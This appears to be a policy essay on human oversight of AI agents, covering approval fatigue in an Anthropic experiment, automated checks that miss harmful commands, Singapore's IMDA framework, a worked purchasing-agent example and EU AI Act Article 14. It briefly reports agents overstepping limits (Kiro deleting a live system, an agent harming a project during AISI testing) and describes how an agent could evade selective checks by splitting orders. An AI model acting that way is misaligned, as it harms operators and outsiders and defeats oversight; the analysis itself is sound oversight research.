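The best evidence on having users approve every action, which looks like the safest arrangement, is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users had stopped paying attention.

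The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

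The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default. But the testers' attention dropped over a session, which fits wider research on automation bias and would be hard to explain by indifference alone.

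The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. The safety company Apollo Research separately tested the check with deliberately harmful actions, and even after improvements the check missed 7% of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's time than approving individual actions. Users rejected only 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected some plans as a matter of taste, and users cannot tell from a plan what an agent will do when something unexpected happens. Still, people seem to engage more with a proposal for the whole task than with repeated requests to run commands.

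### What people could do instead

Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, and IMDA updated it in May. IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee every agent's work continuously at scale. It recommends requiring approval for four kinds of action:

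- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Approval requests should be short and explain the risk, because few people will read a long log. If the approvers are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also wants organisations to audit their overseers by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an action. Response times of two seconds, for example, could reveal a reviewer who approves everything without checking it.

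IMDA's case study of Dayos, an automation company, shows how human oversight can work. Dayos uses an agent to handle its staff's IT support requests, and sorts the requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer checks a selection of the automated cases every two weeks.

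The weak point is deciding which actions are reversible. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor persuaded the agent to reset an employee's password, the company could reset it again and still not get back the files the impostor had copied in the meantime. A fortnightly audit might find the mistake long after the damage was done. Whoever classifies the actions has to consider what other people could do once the agent has acted.

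Another option is to limit what an agent can reach. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. It recommends withholding a dangerous tool rather than telling the agent not to use it, because an agent may ignore or misread an instruction. Such limits protect people even when nobody is monitoring the agent. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted harmfully towards a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted, but the incident showed that an agent can affect outsiders even during a safety test.

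Access limits usually ignore what an agent has already done, so an agent with permission to read customer records and send email can still email those records. Kaptein and colleagues propose software outside the agent that evaluates each proposed action together with the steps before it. It might allow emails in general but require approval for them once the agent has opened confidential files. In theory this handles sequences of actions well, but they present no experimental results, and somebody still has to think of the dangerous combinations.

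People can also let an agent run while they monitor it and keep the power to stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that an automatic kill switch works only if its designers can specify its triggers in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Returning a system to an earlier state works only if a safe earlier state exists. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system, causing a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping the agent after the deletion would not have restored the system.

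In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to combine these measures into a single account. They describe a research-group leader whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent. A monthly summary would come too late if the agent had already told a journalist about unpublished work. So before the agent starts, she sets its rules and values and specifies when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

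A manager delegates to an employee in much the same way, but the employee has absorbed the organisation's habits, and the manager can ask whether they understand why confidentiality matters. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on this with an agent and must make their reasons explicit. Much therefore depends on what people foresee. If the group leader does not think to mention that a particular collaborator works for a competitor, the agent may follow every rule and still reveal too much. Baum and colleagues hold that she would be morally answerable for this even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

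### A purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to order parts and supplies. The agent makes 200 purchasing decisions a day, and a member of staff needs two minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full working day. Checking only the ten largest purchases would take 20 minutes.

If the ten largest orders average €4,000 and the other 190 average €100, the short check covers about two thirds of the money but only 5% of the orders. It would miss an agent that overpays by €20 on every small order, which would cost the company €3,800 a day. The agent might also split a €6,000 order into 12 orders of €500, none of which would reach the top ten. The price of an order is also a poor guide to physical danger, since a €15 valve of the wrong type could cause a gas leak.

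The company also cannot know which ten orders are the largest until the day is over, so it would have to delay them all or check some after the agent has placed them. A fixed threshold, such as €2,000, would let staff approve large orders beforehand, but the number of orders to approve would vary from day to day.

Checking all 200 orders could in principle catch both the valve and the small overpayments. But if the reviewer's attention declined as it did among Anthropic's testers, so that they caught 17% of bad orders among the first 50 and 5% among the other 150, they would catch only 8% overall. An experienced buyer checking orders might do far better than testers checking computer commands, but the company should not assume that a full day of checking gives full protection. Even a perfect reviewer of individual orders could miss a pattern, such as an agent gradually moving all its business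 to one supplier.

| Scheme | Staff time per day | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 200 orders | 6 hours 40 minutes | Mistakes that a tired reviewer approves, and patterns across orders |
| Approve the ten largest | 20 minutes | Small overpayments, split orders and cheap but dangerous parts |
| Limit suppliers, products and daily spending | Little after the initial set-up | Bad choices within the limits |
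| Monitor spending and stop the agent if necessary | Depends on the number of alerts | Orders placed before an alert, and faults that look normal |

None of these schemes would reliably reveal something the agent forgot to order. To catch an omission, someone would have to compare the orders with what the factory needs.

A combination would work better than any single scheme. The company could let the agent buy only from approved suppliers, require an engineer's approval for safety-critical parts, and check the ten largest orders and a random 15 of the other 190. The 25 routine checks would take 50 minutes. If a fault affected one in ten of the smaller orders, the random sample would include at least one faulty order on about 80% of days. A single bad order among the 190 would have only an 8% chance of being sampled, so the company would have to rely on its limits to keep the cost of such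 a mistake low.

### Would selective checks satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not apply to this purchasing agent, because ordinary company purchasing is not among the uses listed in Annex III. It would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but the Commission's thinking about how to regulate them is still preliminary.

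The wording of Article 14 leaves room for selective checks, since only its rule on biometric identification requires people to confirm each result. Baum and colleagues say their approach is arguably compatible with the article. Anthropic opposes any rule requiring people to approve every action. This position suits its business but is also consistent with its evidence.

Spain's AI agency usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that companies must provide evidence of oversight for each action an agent takes. A complete log could provide this evidence by showing which rule allowed each action and which actions went to a person. *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), published by the computing society ACM, reports that an ACM committee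 found EU rules insufficient for agents and wanted continuous oversight.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues, more fundamentally, that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents at all. For example, an overseer may be unable to undo a payment an agent has sent or a message it has published. The paper also argues that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the complex oversight measures that providers specify. That point is debatable, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but vague instructions would leave them a lot of freedom.

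The first objection is convincing against a scheme that relies on a stop button alone, but weaker against one that sorts actions by whether people can undo them. People can override an irreversible action only before it happens, so the agent should need approval for it or be unable to do it. They can correct a reversible action later if somebody finds the mistake in time. A selective scheme that meets both conditions could reasonably count as effective, but one that just picks the largest or most visible actions should not.

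Automated checks can help choose what people see, but they cannot replace human overseers, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". A provider could include a check like Anthropic's among its oversight measures and have people regularly examine a sample of what it blocked and allowed. Given how badly the testers did on their own, this would be a better use of people's attention than approving commands.

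Oversight is hardest when nearly every decision matters. A hiring agent screening 400 applicants can collect documents and schedule interviews with little supervision. But if it rejects 380 of them, reviewers can't check only the most important rejections, because each rejected person loses a chance at the job. IMDA describes a recruitment company, X0PA, that keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection. This helps only if the recruiters also look at applicants the agent ranked low. Checking 20 of the rejected applicants at random could reveal a widespread bias, but it would not help anyone wrongly rejected among the other 360. For decisions like these, the provider may have to give the agent a smaller role.

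The company that builds such an agent may not have enough information to decide this alone. The Future Society, a non-profit, analysed agents under the AI Act in 2025. In a talk about that analysis, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet explained that the Act regulates an agent both as a system and through the general-purpose model it contains. Model providers would map the broad ways an agent could cause harm, system providers would work out specific scenarios, and deployers would have a simpler task. Staes-Polet thought model providers had a particular responsibility because of their resources and expertise.

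That division is sensible, but it works only if each party gets the information it needs. The maker of a hiring agent can decide when the agent must ask a recruiter, but only the model's developer may know how often the model ignores such an instruction. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act does not require model providers to disclose enough detail for this kind of oversight. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the European standards for high-risk systems to explain how people should oversee autonomous agents. A useful standard would also extend tests with planted errors to whole runs of an agent, and count how many harmful actions the agent completes before someone stops it.
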